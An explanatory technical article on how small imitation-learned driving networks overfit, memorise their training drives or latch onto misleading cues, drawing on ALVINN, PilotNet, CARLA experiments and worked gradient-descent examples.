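# Over-training and misleading features in small imitation-learned driving networks

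## What does it mean for a driving network to fit its data and learn nothing useful?

Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to drive by copying a skilled driver. While a person drives, a computer records the car's sensor readings and the driver's action at each moment. A training program then adjusts the network until its output, given only the sensor readings, is close to the driver's action. The idea is nearly forty years old. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from ALVINN, the network with which Dean Pomerleau steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, through NVIDIA's PilotNet of 2016, to current systems that plan a whole path instead of a steering angle. In simulators, the driver is often an autopilot program with access to the exact map, rather than a person.

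A network trained to imitate a driver can match the driver closely, frame after frame, without learning anything that would keep a car on the road. This is because training minimizes the difference between the network's output and the driver's actions.

### From a camera frame to a steering command

A recording is a list of N pairs. Each pair holds an observation o, usually a camera image, and the action a that the driver took, here a steering angle. Write f(o) for the network's answer and θ for all its adjustable numbers, or weights. The commonest measure of disagreement, the loss, is the mean squared error:

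$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(o_i)-a_i\bigr)^2$$

Because the loss squares each error, one mistake of 10 degrees adds as much to it as a hundred mistakes of 1 degree. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained PilotNet on this loss, with steering expressed as one divided by the turning radius, so that straight ahead is zero and not infinity. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, use a variant in which the network outputs a probability distribution over actions and is penalised for giving the driver's action a low probability. Both losses compare the network's output with a recorded action and make no reference to the road, so any way of making the output match the action will lower them.

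*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a version of ALVINN small enough to follow by hand. Software shrinks each picture from the van's camera to 30 by 32 pixels, which gives 960 input values. Each of five intermediate or "hidden" units multiplies all 960 values by its own weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Each of 30 output units does the same with the five hidden values. The output units form a row of steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, with straight ahead in the middle. If the road bends gently left, a well-trained network produces a hill of activity a little left of the middle, and the van steers towards the hill's centre of mass, which may fall between two units.

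The training target is also a hill. A unit d places from the driver's steering direction should have the value e^(−d²/10). If the driver steers halfway between two units, those two should be 0.98, their neighbours 0.80, and the next ones out 0.54. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error, then shifts every weight slightly to bring the output closer to the target.

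### How small is small?

The 1991 network has 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights, not counting biases (one constant offset per unit). Pomerleau's original 1988 network, described in *ALVINN*, had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, which gives 36,627 weights by the same calculation. He shrank the network after finding that five hidden units were enough to drive accurately.

A small driving network has somewhere between a few thousand and a few million weights. PilotNet has about 250,000 weights but some 27 million connections, because each convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the whole image. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) uses a network of 94,882 weights to drive a miniature car round a printed road mat. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) uses one of 1,358,211 weights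 in CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a larger system, with 79.9 million weights, as a light alternative to planners of about 4 and 10 billion. Only 1.45 million of its weights were trained on driving data.

Whether a network has enough weights to memorise its training data depends on how much data there is. ALVINN trained on a rolling set of 200 images, about 25 weights for every image. PilotNet's 72 hours of driving, sampled ten times a second, give at most 2.6 million images, or ten for every weight.

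### Which data, and who is driving

Engineers divide the recording into three sets before training. They use the training data to set the network's weights, and the validation data to choose its size and settings and decide when to stop training. They use the held-out data, which many papers call test data, only for the final score. *Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization to Find Lightweight CNN Models for Autonomous Steering* (Butani, Kaddis and Chung, 2025) splits 2,957 images of one circular brick path into 70% training, 20% validation and 10% test. But its search program, which breeds candidate networks and keeps the best, scores them on the test images, so those images in effect serve as validation data.

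Overfitting is good performance on the training frames and poor performance on new ones. Memorisation is its extreme form, in which the network fits individual frames without learning any rule that carries over to others. Over-training means continuing to fit the training data after performance on new data has stopped improving or begun to fall. Butani and colleagues guard against it with early stopping, which ends a run after four passes through the data without an improvement in squared error. They also argue that overfitting is often harmless if the vehicle only drives a fixed set of routes. That seems fair for a shuttle on a campus loop, as long as the light and scenery don't change.

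A spurious feature is an input that correlates with the correct action in the recording but does not determine it. Pomerleau describes an early example in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. He trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. The network drove well in the direction it was trained on but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left.

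It also matters whether the network's outputs affect the frames it receives during the test. In open-loop evaluation, the network receives recorded frames and a program compares its outputs with the recorded actions, so the outputs don't change the next frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the network's outputs move the car, on a road or in a simulator, and the car's new position determines the next frame. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks in CARLA, scored them both ways and found that the two scores were only weakly correlated. A network with very low prediction error could be "catastrophically bad at actual driving", and one with a fairly high error could drive well.

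Even far larger models can plan turns well from recorded frames but fail most turns when they control the car. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on turns. Four of them also had scores on a benchmark that judges plans made from recorded frames, where 86–95% of their plans for turns succeeded. When the six models controlled the car in simulators built from real driving logs, they passed 36% of turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

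### The network that always goes straight

The simplest useless network outputs the same steering angle for every image. In an invented recording of 1,000 frames, 900 show a straight road, where the driver's steering angle is 0°. Another 50 show a left bend, where the driver steers 10° left, and 50 show a right bend, where the driver steers 10° right. A network that always outputs 0° is exactly right in 90% of the frames. A second network does follow the road, but shakily, and is 1.5° off in every frame.

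| Frames | Number | Mean absolute error, always straight | Mean absolute error, shaky road-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1.0° | 1.5° |
| Straight | 900 | 0° | 1.5° |
| Left bend | 50 | 10° | 1.5° |
| Right bend | 50 | 10° | 1.5° |

The network that always steers straight has the lower overall average error. The lower rows show that it misses every bend by the full 10°, so it would leave the road at the first one. Squared error ranks the two networks correctly here, with 10 for the always-straight network and 2.25 for the other, but only because the bends are sharp. If the bends were 4°, the always-straight network would score 1.6 and again rank first.

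Training can produce a network that always outputs the same steering angle, because the mean of the recorded angles gives a lower squared error than any other constant. That mean is zero when left and right bends balance. A network's steering error is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the error of this constant on the same frames.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the steering commands in Kieto's training data have an average size of 0.030, so a network that always steered straight would have an error of roughly 0.030. Kieto's network had an error of 0.056 after one pass through the data, which is worse than always steering straight, and 0.013 after ten. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than 0.013 suggests by itself. The statistic R² measures this gain over a constant prediction, but it has to be computed on the whole dataset. Kieto's training program computed it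 on short continuous slices of driving, in which the steering barely varies, and produced values around −3,500.

The 90% in the example is realistic. Kieto deliberately balanced the recordings among left turns, right turns and straight crossings, but 89.47% of the training samples were still straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the road before and after it. At the tenth pass the squared error on right turns was nearly twice that on straight road.

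Benchmarks for large planners have the same weakness. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used set of real recordings, is straight driving. They tested a rule that continues straight at the current speed. Its predicted positions were on average 0.83 m from the driver's, compared with 1.03 m for the camera-based planner UniAD without access to the car's own speed. Yet the rule's paths ran into the kerb in 8.62% of cases, against 1.93% for UniAD. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) splits the same recordings by manoeuvre and reports that another planner, VAD, does well on straights but much worse on turns. The split also works in closed loop. On one of their three simulators, Gao and colleagues found four models that passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56%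 of turns.

Pomerleau foresaw a form of the problem specific to ALVINN, which trained while a person drove. A long straight stretch would make the network "forget" curves and learn to always steer straight ahead. Pomerleau called this overlearning, and countered it partly by discarding the images that the network already handled best from the rolling training set. For PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues added extra frames of curves. Antonelo and colleagues weight each sample by how rare its action is, and the rarest action in their data is pulling away when a traffic light turns green. Their network completed every route in its training town without an infraction only with the weighting. Balancing the data only by left, straight and right would have missed part of that fault, so the categories have to include any action the driver rarely takes.

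### Other ways to fit the recording

A constant answer is the easiest fault to catch. Four others can survive a score split by manoeuvre.

A network that has memorised its training frames handles bends well only if they appear in its training data. Testing it on new drives reveals this, provided those drives differ from the training data.

A network that relies on a misleading cue can still pass that test. If Pomerleau had recorded a fresh drive along the dirt road in the same direction, the ditch would have been on the right again and the network would still have scored well. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) makes the general point that recorded demonstrations alone do not separate spurious correlations from true causes. Telling them apart requires altering the cue or driving where it is absent.

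A network can also fit its data by copying. Because a car's motion changes smoothly, a network that receives the car's speed or recent motion can score well by continuing whatever the driver was just doing. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a simple network the car's past motion and no camera image, and it matched planners that had cameras. The obvious check for copying is to withhold the image and see whether the network still scores well.

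The last fault is that a network may imitate the driver accurately, using the right features, and still fail as soon as the car leaves the driver's path. As Pomerleau noted, a person who keeps to the middle of the road supplies no examples of returning to it, and small errors can take the car to unfamiliar views where the errors grow. Open-loop scores on ordinary recordings give little warning of this. Couto and colleagues found that the version of their larger network with the lowest validation loss was not the one that drove best, and they chose between versions by testing their driving in simulation. Small networks do not always fail this way, though. Kieto's drove for hours on empty simulated roads without a collision, although Kieto kept no systematic log of those runs.

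These faults can occur together, and several may produce the same symptom, so they need different tests. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how NVIDIA tuned PilotNet for a demonstration in Las Vegas with data from the demonstration course. When the fencing and banners around the course changed, the car no longer stayed in its lanes. Retraining on the spot, with different lighting and different objects along the edge, fixed the problem. New data would help whether the network had memorised the course or was steering by the banners, so the fix does not show which had happened. Moving the banners would disrupt the driving in either case. Putting the same banners round a different course would distinguish the two faults, because a network that steered by the banners might still stay in its lane there, while one that had memorised the old course would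 not.

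## How can a small network memorise its training drives, and does longer training make it worse?

A network with fewer weights than training frames can still memorise its training drives, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 18 mph moves 40 cm from one frame to the next. The road looks almost the same and the driver's steering has hardly changed, so a network that fits one frame will nearly fit the next few dozen too. Whether the network can memorise a recording therefore depends on the number of different situations in it, which is far smaller than the number of frames.

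### How many examples are in a drive?

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough count. Suppose the correlation between the steering angle now and the steering angle later dies away exponentially. A recording of length T then holds about

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{T}{2\tau}$$

independent examples, where τ is the time the correlation takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. The 2 is there because each frame resembles the frames before it as well as those after it. Ten minutes of driving at 20 Hz gives 12,000 frames. With a τ of 2 seconds, the effective number is 600/(2 × 2) = 150, or one for every 80 frames.

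This is a heuristic. Statisticians derived the formula to judge how precisely they could estimate an average from correlated data, and it may not count what a network can learn from. The view may change faster than the steering, as on a straight street lined with varied houses. A second lap of the same road doubles the count but adds few new views. The 2 seconds is also an assumption, which an engineer would have to check for each recording.

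Even so, the count makes a large difference. The table applies the same 2 seconds to the 1991 ALVINN design with a hypothetical ten-minute recording, to PilotNet, and to the training share of the data Kieto used for the CARLA network.

| Network | Weights | Frames | Effective examples | Weights per effective example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN, 10 minutes | 4,950 | 12,000 | 150 | 33 |
| PilotNet, 72 hours | about 250,000 | 2.6 million | about 65,000 | about 4 |
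| Kieto's network, 2.3 hours | 1,358,211 | 165,777 | about 2,070 | about 660 |

PilotNet had ten images for every weight, but by this count it had only about one independent example for every four weights. None of the three networks is clearly too small to memorise its training drives.

### What the theorems assume

Several theorems address the stricter question of whether a network of a given size can reproduce any list of answers, even random ones, for a given set of inputs. Most concern networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

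Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise the answers for n images of d pixels. Their construction uses the same set of weights to reduce each image to a single number, then sorts the images by that number. Each image gets its own ReLU unit, which switches on just below that image's number. Starting from the lowest number, the construction sets each unit's output weight so that the network gives the right answer for that unit's image. The units for higher numbers are still off for that image, so they don't affect its answer.

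For 150 images of 960 pixels, the network in the theorem has 1,260 weights, about a quarter of what ALVINN had. But it also has 150 hidden units, and ALVINN had only five. So the theorem does not apply to ALVINN, even though ALVINN had enough weights.

A second hidden layer greatly reduces the width needed. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that the product of the two widths need only be about four times the number of images. By their exact formula, layers of 28 and 24 units can fit any 150 steering angles, and two layers of 220 units can fit any 12,000. With 960 inputs, the larger network has about 260,000 weights, roughly as many as PilotNet, although the theorem does not cover PilotNet's convolutional layers.

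The same paper also proves that a single hidden layer of five ReLU units cannot fit some sets of just eight images. An example is eight images that lie along a straight line in pixel space, with answers that alternate between left and right. Along that line, the network's output consists of straight pieces with at most one bend per unit. Fitting the alternating answers requires six bends, so five units are not enough.

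Memorisation is much easier with real images because they don't lie along a line. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) shows that 4 × n/d ReLU units, with n/d rounded up, can fit any answers for n images of d pixels each. This assumes that the images are in general position, meaning that no flat surface through the d-dimensional pixel space contains more than d of them. With 960 pixels, four units are enough for up to 960 images, and 150 images may need no hidden units at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that a purely linear model can fit any answers if it has at least as many inputs as examples and no example is a weighted sum of the others.

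So five hidden units can be enough to memorise a drive that amounts to 150 examples, but only in a simplified network with one output. ALVINN's five hidden units had to produce 30 outputs at once and were not ReLUs, so neither the guarantee nor the limit applies to it exactly.

These results also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The four-unit construction works inside a slab of pixel space thin enough to exclude every other image, which requires very large weights. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a more realistic bound for two-way choices such as left or right. If the weights are limited in size and the network must answer correctly by a clear margin, the number of hidden units times the number of inputs must be at least on the order of the number of examples. For ALVINN that product is 4,800, so it probably couldn't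 fit random answers to 12,000 unrelated images, though it could fit them to 150.

### Shuffling the steering angles

An engineer can test directly whether a network can memorise its training data, without using the theorems. Zhang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, by replacing every label with a random one and training as before. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units and 1.2 million weights learned 99.3% of the random labels but scored 10.6% on new photographs, about what guessing would give. It had about 24 weights per photograph, close to ALVINN's ratio of weights to images in its rolling training set.

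A small convolutional network that learned the random labels perfectly also classified 85.8% of new photographs correctly when trained on the true labels, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes this as a puzzle, because networks that can fit random labels are not limited to simple rules, yet these networks still learned something from the true labels that applied to new photographs.

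The driving version of the test keeps the network, the images and the training program, but shuffles the steering angles so that each image gets one from elsewhere in the recording. The images then contain no information about their angles, so the network can only get its training error below that of the best constant answer by memorising. Shuffling does not change the best constant answer, because the set of angles is the same. In the invented recording from the previous section, with 900 straight frames and 100 frames of 10° bends, always steering straight gives a squared error of 10. If training on the shuffled recording ended with an error of 0.5, the network would have memorised about 95% of the variation in steering.

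The shuffling method matters a lot. If the engineer shuffles frame by frame, near-identical images receive unrelated angles, which are much harder to fit than the angles from a real drive. A small network could fail at that and still easily memorise real drives. A fairer test cuts the steering record into blocks several times longer than τ, perhaps 10 seconds, and swaps whole blocks between stretches of road. Each image then has a wrong angle, but its neighbours have nearly the same one. The shuffled run should also get more passes through the data than the real one before anyone concludes that the network can't fit the shuffled angles, because random labels take longer to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that they lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

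A low error on shuffled steering shows that the network could have memorised its drives, but not that it did. If the error is high, the same network with the same training cannot have got its good score on the real recording by memorising it wholesale. It must have found some rule, though possibly a bad one, such as keeping the ditch on the right.

### ALVINN on a long straight road

Pomerleau encountered over-training without repeated passes over a fixed recording. He first trained ALVINN on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, showing it each one 30 to 40 times. Generating the scenes took about six hours of computer time. When the drawn roads were less curved than the real one, the network performed poorly at sharp bends. He therefore switched to training it on live camera images while a person drove the van.

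This caused the overlearning described above. On a long straight stretch, the correct steering is the same for every new image, and each update moves the weights a little further towards it. The updates also change the weights that respond to bends, and there are no images of bends to produce an error that would correct them. The error stays low throughout the straight stretch, so it only becomes apparent at the next bend that the network has forgotten how to steer through curves.

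Pomerleau's remedy had two parts. The first was to make 14 extra copies of each camera image, seven shifted left and seven right in steps of 0.25 m, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 m from its true position. The software moved pixels near the bottom of the image further than those at the top, because they show the nearby road. It also adjusted the steering angle for each copy to match the shift. The copies gave the network examples of returning to the middle of the road, and a range of steering angles even on a straight stretch.

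The second part was a buffer of 200 images. In each cycle, 15 new images replaced 15 old ones. The program removed the ten old images with the lowest error and another five at random. On a straight road, the images with the lowest error are mostly views of straight road, so the harder views of bends stayed in. Without random removal, the buffer would slowly fill with images for which the driver had briefly steered wrongly, because the network would never fit them well enough for them to be among the ten with the lowest error.

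After each replacement, the network made one training pass through the buffer. About 50 of these cycles, which took five minutes at 4 mph, were enough for ALVINN to drive along parts of the road it had not seen, in varied weather.

By these figures, the whole run used about 50 camera images, and the 200 examples in the buffer could come from as few as 14 of them. Random removal was also slow to clear out steering mistakes. A single image recorded during a mistake added 15 wrong examples. An example that the network never fitted had about a 1 in 38 chance of removal per cycle, so about a quarter of such examples would survive a full run of 50 cycles. ALVINN still drove well, which suggests that its road-following task was forgiving.

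Training programs today usually draw frames in random order from the whole recording, which mixes bends with straights and makes this kind of forgetting less of a danger. It doesn't correct the imbalance between the number of straight and bend frames.

### Does the lowest validation loss mark the best driver?

When the recording is fixed, over-training comes from making too many passes over it. At first, training and validation error both fall because the network is learning things that hold on any road. Later it starts to fit details of individual frames, such as a shadow or a twitch of the driver's hand, so training error keeps falling while validation error levels off or rises.

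Stopping training early sometimes clearly helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a large network on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs with no measures against overfitting. Its accuracy on new photographs peaked at 63.2%, then fell to 59.8% as training continued. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from stopping early.

The lowest validation loss is a poor guide to which saved version, or checkpoint, of a network will best control a car or robot. Couto and colleagues found this with their miniature car, and the robotics literature has firmer numbers. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) tested every checkpoint of its robot-arm networks in simulation. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 10% to 100% less often than the best one, and choosing the last checkpoint was no safer. Luck probably explains part of the difference, because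 the best of many noisy success rates will look better than it is, but it cannot explain a fall of 100%.

The most detailed recent evidence also comes from a robot arm. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of network to put a green ball in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and ran 930 trials on the real arm. For three of the kinds, Cowling also tested ten checkpoints from each of 70 training runs on 25 held-out demonstrations. Two of these three, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, generate actions by removing noise in steps. Their validation loss was lowest at the first checkpoint and then rose two- to five-fold, while the error in their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Early stopping based on validation loss would have ended all these runs a tenth of the way through.

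The two measures disagree because the loss measures how well the network repairs a recorded action at every level of added noise, while the arm carries out only the finished action. For the third kind, ACT, the loss directly measures error in the actions, and both measures levelled off together. The loss of a small steering network trained on squared error also measures action error directly. A rising loss is therefore weak evidence of over-training in a noise-removing planner, but stronger evidence in a small steering network.

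Action error can also be misleading. Cowling found no relation between held-out action error and success among networks that had the same demonstrations and differed only in their random starting point. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error of all when trained on demonstrations that included an idle period before the arm moved, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, mostly because the arm never left its resting position. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the real arm, so this experiment doesn't show whether success can rise during a run while the validation loss worsens. However, Cowling cites a simulated experiment from 2024 in which this happened with Diffusion Policy. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) also found that success in simulation generally rose with more training, across three kinds of network and five tasks.

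*Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that squared error tracks a robot's success more closely when it is measured only on the parts of a task where precision matters. For a car, these could be bends and junctions. But not every driving-specific score is an improvement. Across 20 checkpoints of the driving planner *iPad* (2025), those that scored better at avoiding collisions on recorded data tended to drive worse in simulation.

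Success can also swing from one checkpoint to the next for reasons unrelated to over-training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained small four-layer networks to imitate an expert controlling simulated walking robots. They made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps each and an expert that always acted the same way in the same situation. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the simulator's reward for the distance and stability of the walk swung wildly, even between versions of the network one update apart.

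Training computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains some noise. The noise barely changes any single action, but each slightly different action leads to a slightly different position. Over many actions the differences grow, until one version of the network walks and a version from a nearby update falls. These swings in performance continued when the network got fresh demonstrations at every training step, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger batches and a falling learning rate reduced the swings but required considerably more computing. The effective remedy that needed the least computing was a running average of the weights from recent updates.

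A walking robot falls more easily than a car leaves its lane, so a driving network's performance may vary less between checkpoints. On the real arm, Cowling found that averaging made no difference for π0.5 (the fourth kind of network) or for Diffusion Policy trained on demonstrations with the idle start cut off. When Diffusion Policy was trained with the idle start left in, the arm began to move in 12 of 20 trials with averaging and 2 of 20 without, but variation between training runs could explain the difference. Still, if checkpoint 40 drove worse than checkpoint 30 in a simulator, that alone would not show over-training. Several neighbouring checkpoints would have to show the same decline.

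Some declines are real and large. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), the average score fell from 802 at the best checkpoint to 218 at the last. However, the method alternates cloning with reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. Conflict between the two is one of several possible causes, so the drop isn't clear evidence of harm from cloning for too long.

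### Does a smaller network rely less on misleading cues?

One argument for using a smaller network is that large ones can memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues made a version of this argument in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). For one of their tasks, they trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird, and gave extra weight to the exceptions. Making the network larger improved its average accuracy but worsened its accuracy on the exceptions.

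Their explanation is that a large network can rely on the background and memorise the few photographs where that fails, whereas a network too small to memorise them has to rely on the bird. Similarly, if a ditch lay on the right in 95% of driving frames, a large network could steer by the ditch and memorise the other 5%, while a small one would have to steer by the road.

But the small network may instead get the 5% wrong. Whether it does depends on how heavily training weights those errors, and ordinary training gives them no extra weight. Pham, Chan and colleagues tested ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization* (2021) and found that larger networks did no worse on the exceptions, and sometimes better. The two results are compatible because small size helps only when training gives extra weight to errors on the exceptions and the network cannot memorise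 them.

On Pomerleau's dirt road, the ditch was on the right in every frame, so a network of any size could fit the recording by using the ditch. ALVINN was tiny and still made mistakes when the ditch was on the left.

The 2021 robot-arm experiments also give little reason to prefer small networks in general. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* reports that adding a larger output network to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, lowered success on every task, probably through overfitting. But a shallower image-processing part cut success by 25–62%, and a smaller memory cut it by 3–58%. For plain cloning without memory, the larger output network worked better.

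A network's inputs could matter more than its size. Success fell by 49–88% when networks given exact object positions also received the speed of the gripper or the state of the arm's joints. The extra inputs were accurate but unnecessary, and the suggested explanation is again overfitting. For a small driving network, then, removing an input it doesn't need may be a better precaution than removing weights.

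### One racing track and two simulated towns

Small racing cars provide a direct test of whether a cloned network can drive on a track it didn't train on. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used a network with two layers and 256 hidden units. It took in a scan of distances to the track walls and output steering and speed. It trained on 20,000 actions from an expert program that knew the car's exact position and followed a set line.

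In that benchmark, the networks that imitated the slower experts completed the training track but failed on new ones. The network that imitated the fastest expert, which averaged 8.24 m/s, failed on the training track as well. *End2Race* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits this exception and reports that all the imitation-trained networks completed the training track.

The table below shows the results on an unseen track at the middle speed. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over whenever the network's action differs too much from the expert's. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column shows how far the network's actions differed overall from the expert's, with 0 meaning no difference.

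| Training | Distance driven | Full lap? | Difference from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 7.84 m | No | 0.77 |
| HG-DAgger | 12.34 m | No | 0.12 |
| PPO | 12.69 m | No | 1.09 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 151.23 m | Yes | 0.59 |

At the expert's average speed of 6.39 m/s, 7.84 m is about 1.2 seconds of driving. Such an early crash suggests memorisation, but a network that had learned a sound rule for the middle of the track could crash just as quickly if it couldn't correct small errors. Sun and colleagues don't report the error on held-out recordings, which would distinguish between these explanations.

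A small network was large enough to drive the unseen track, at least in simulation. The network trained first by cloning and then with PPO completed a lap, although its actions were less like the expert's than those of the HG-DAgger network, which crashed after 12 m. On a real miniature car, however, the cloned network drove 6.44 m both with and without PPO training.

A cloned network can still drive well on new tracks after training on only one. Qiao and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 850,556 weights on one simulated track, using eight-second demonstrations of overtaking. Before any reinforcement learning, it completed laps of three unseen tracks slightly faster than its expert. When it raced against another car, it avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs on the training track and in 77–82% on the others, a gap so small that memorising the track can explain little of its performance.

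The demonstrations began at 80 different points and took the car well away from the middle of the track, which may be why they generalised so well. Qiao and colleagues also hid the car's speed at random during training to keep the network from simply copying it. They stopped after 500 passes and say that further training would have lowered the loss but risked overfitting, without improving performance.

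Kieto's CARLA network seems to be an even stronger counterexample. It trained on 448 recordings of an autopilot driving in two simulated towns, most about 30 seconds long. Each recording began with the car shifted by up to 0.25 m and rotated by up to 3° from its normal alignment.

Kieto measured the training run in detail. The table reports turn F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the network catches most of the real turns and makes few false ones.

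| Passes through the data | Validation loss | Turn F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0126 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.78 |
| 50–53 | 0.0007 | 0.82 |

Shortly after the tenth pass, the training and validation losses both jumped, with the validation loss peaking at 37 times its earlier level. Turn F1 fell to zero. Both measures recovered by about the twentieth pass. Over-training would have lowered the training loss while the validation loss rose, so this was some other instability. Kieto did not investigate the cause. Butani and colleagues' rule of stopping after four passes without improvement would have ended the run during the spike, before the loss halved again.

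The validation loss was still falling at the end of training, but it was unlikely to reveal memorised routes because the validation frames came from the same 448 recordings as the training frames. Kieto released the version from the tenth pass and does not report comparing its driving with that of later versions.

The evidence about the network's driving comes from observation rather than measurement. The hours of collision-free driving covered both training and held-out routes, and Kieto also saw the network follow a curved multi-lane road in a town absent from its training data. An earlier version, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, reportedly crashed in about one run in ten. Under the 2-second assumption, seven minutes is about 105 independent examples.

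A network that had only memorised its routes could not have done this. But along with the camera image, the network received at every moment 25 points along the middle of the lane ahead, computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. During data collection, the simulator also drew these points into the camera images. A network that follows such points can drive in any town where they are available, even if it has not learned to recognise the road in the camera images.

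## Why does training settle on a misleading cue instead of the road?

A network first learns to use whichever input reduces its error fastest, which may not be the input that determines the steering. Gradient descent, the method used to train almost all neural networks, starts from small weights and changes each one at every step in proportion to how steeply the error falls as that weight changes. A strong cue can therefore gain weight long before a faint view of the road does, even if the cue is slightly unreliable and the view of the road is perfectly reliable.

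### A faint road and a strong cue

An example with two inputs is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose the correct steering angle y averages zero and has a variance of 1, so that always steering straight gives a mean squared error of 1.00. The road input equals 0.1y, which is exact but faint, like a worn lane line. The cue equals y plus random noise with a variance of 0.1. It might be the size of a dark patch of verge in the corner of the picture. The network multiplies the road input by a weight w_r and the cue by a weight w_c, then adds the two. Its error is

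$$L=(0.1\,w_r+w_c-1)^2+0.1\,w_c^2$$

The second term is the noise from the cue. The best weights, 10 for the road and 0 for the cue, bring the error to zero.

Both weights start at zero, where the slope of the error is −0.2 for the road weight and −2 for the cue weight, so the cue weight grows ten times as fast. Soon the cue accounts for most of the steering. This leaves little error to correct, and the slope for the road weight shrinks to less than a tenth of its starting value.

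Training here has a fast part, in which both weights grow together, and a slow part, in which weight moves from the cue to the road. Their speeds are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which has rows (0.01, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1). The eigenvalues are 1.109 and 0.0009, so the slow part takes about 1,200 times as long.

The fast part alone would bring the road weight to 0.08 and the cue weight to 0.90, with an error of about 0.09. If the cue then kept varying as before but lost its link to the steering, the error would rise to 1.88. That is far worse than always steering straight, because the network would be steering by an irrelevant cue. The table shows how both weights change during training with a step size of 0.1.

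| Training steps | Road weight | Cue weight | Error while the cue works | Error once the cue loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 1.85 |
| 2,000 | 3.09 | 0.63 | 0.043 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 8.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between steps 20 and 120, the error falls only from 0.089 to 0.086, so an engineer could easily think training is finished. But if the cue failed, the network would do no better than always steering straight until it had trained for about 1,750 steps.

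This fault comes from stopping training too soon, the opposite of over-training, so early stopping could make it permanent. Validation error does not reveal the fault, because it keeps falling slowly for as long as the cue works in the validation data.

More training helps here only because the cue is noisy. With a noiseless cue, the weights would settle at 0.10 and 0.99 with zero error, and further training would not change them. Pomerleau's dirt road, where the ditch was always on the right, was close to this noiseless case.

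Rescaling the inputs helps too. If both had a variance of 1, the slow part would take 42 times as long as the fast part instead of 1,200. But an engineer can only rescale the network's inputs, which in a camera image are pixels, and brightening every pixel doesn't make a thin lane line stand out from a large patch of grass.

### What makes a cue easy to learn?

Xing, Luo and colleagues make a similar calculation for robots in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). In a linear model with all its weights at zero, the slope for each input is proportional to the input's covariance with the correct action. Doubling an input's range doubles its slope, so an irrelevant input that varies widely can gain weight early in training.

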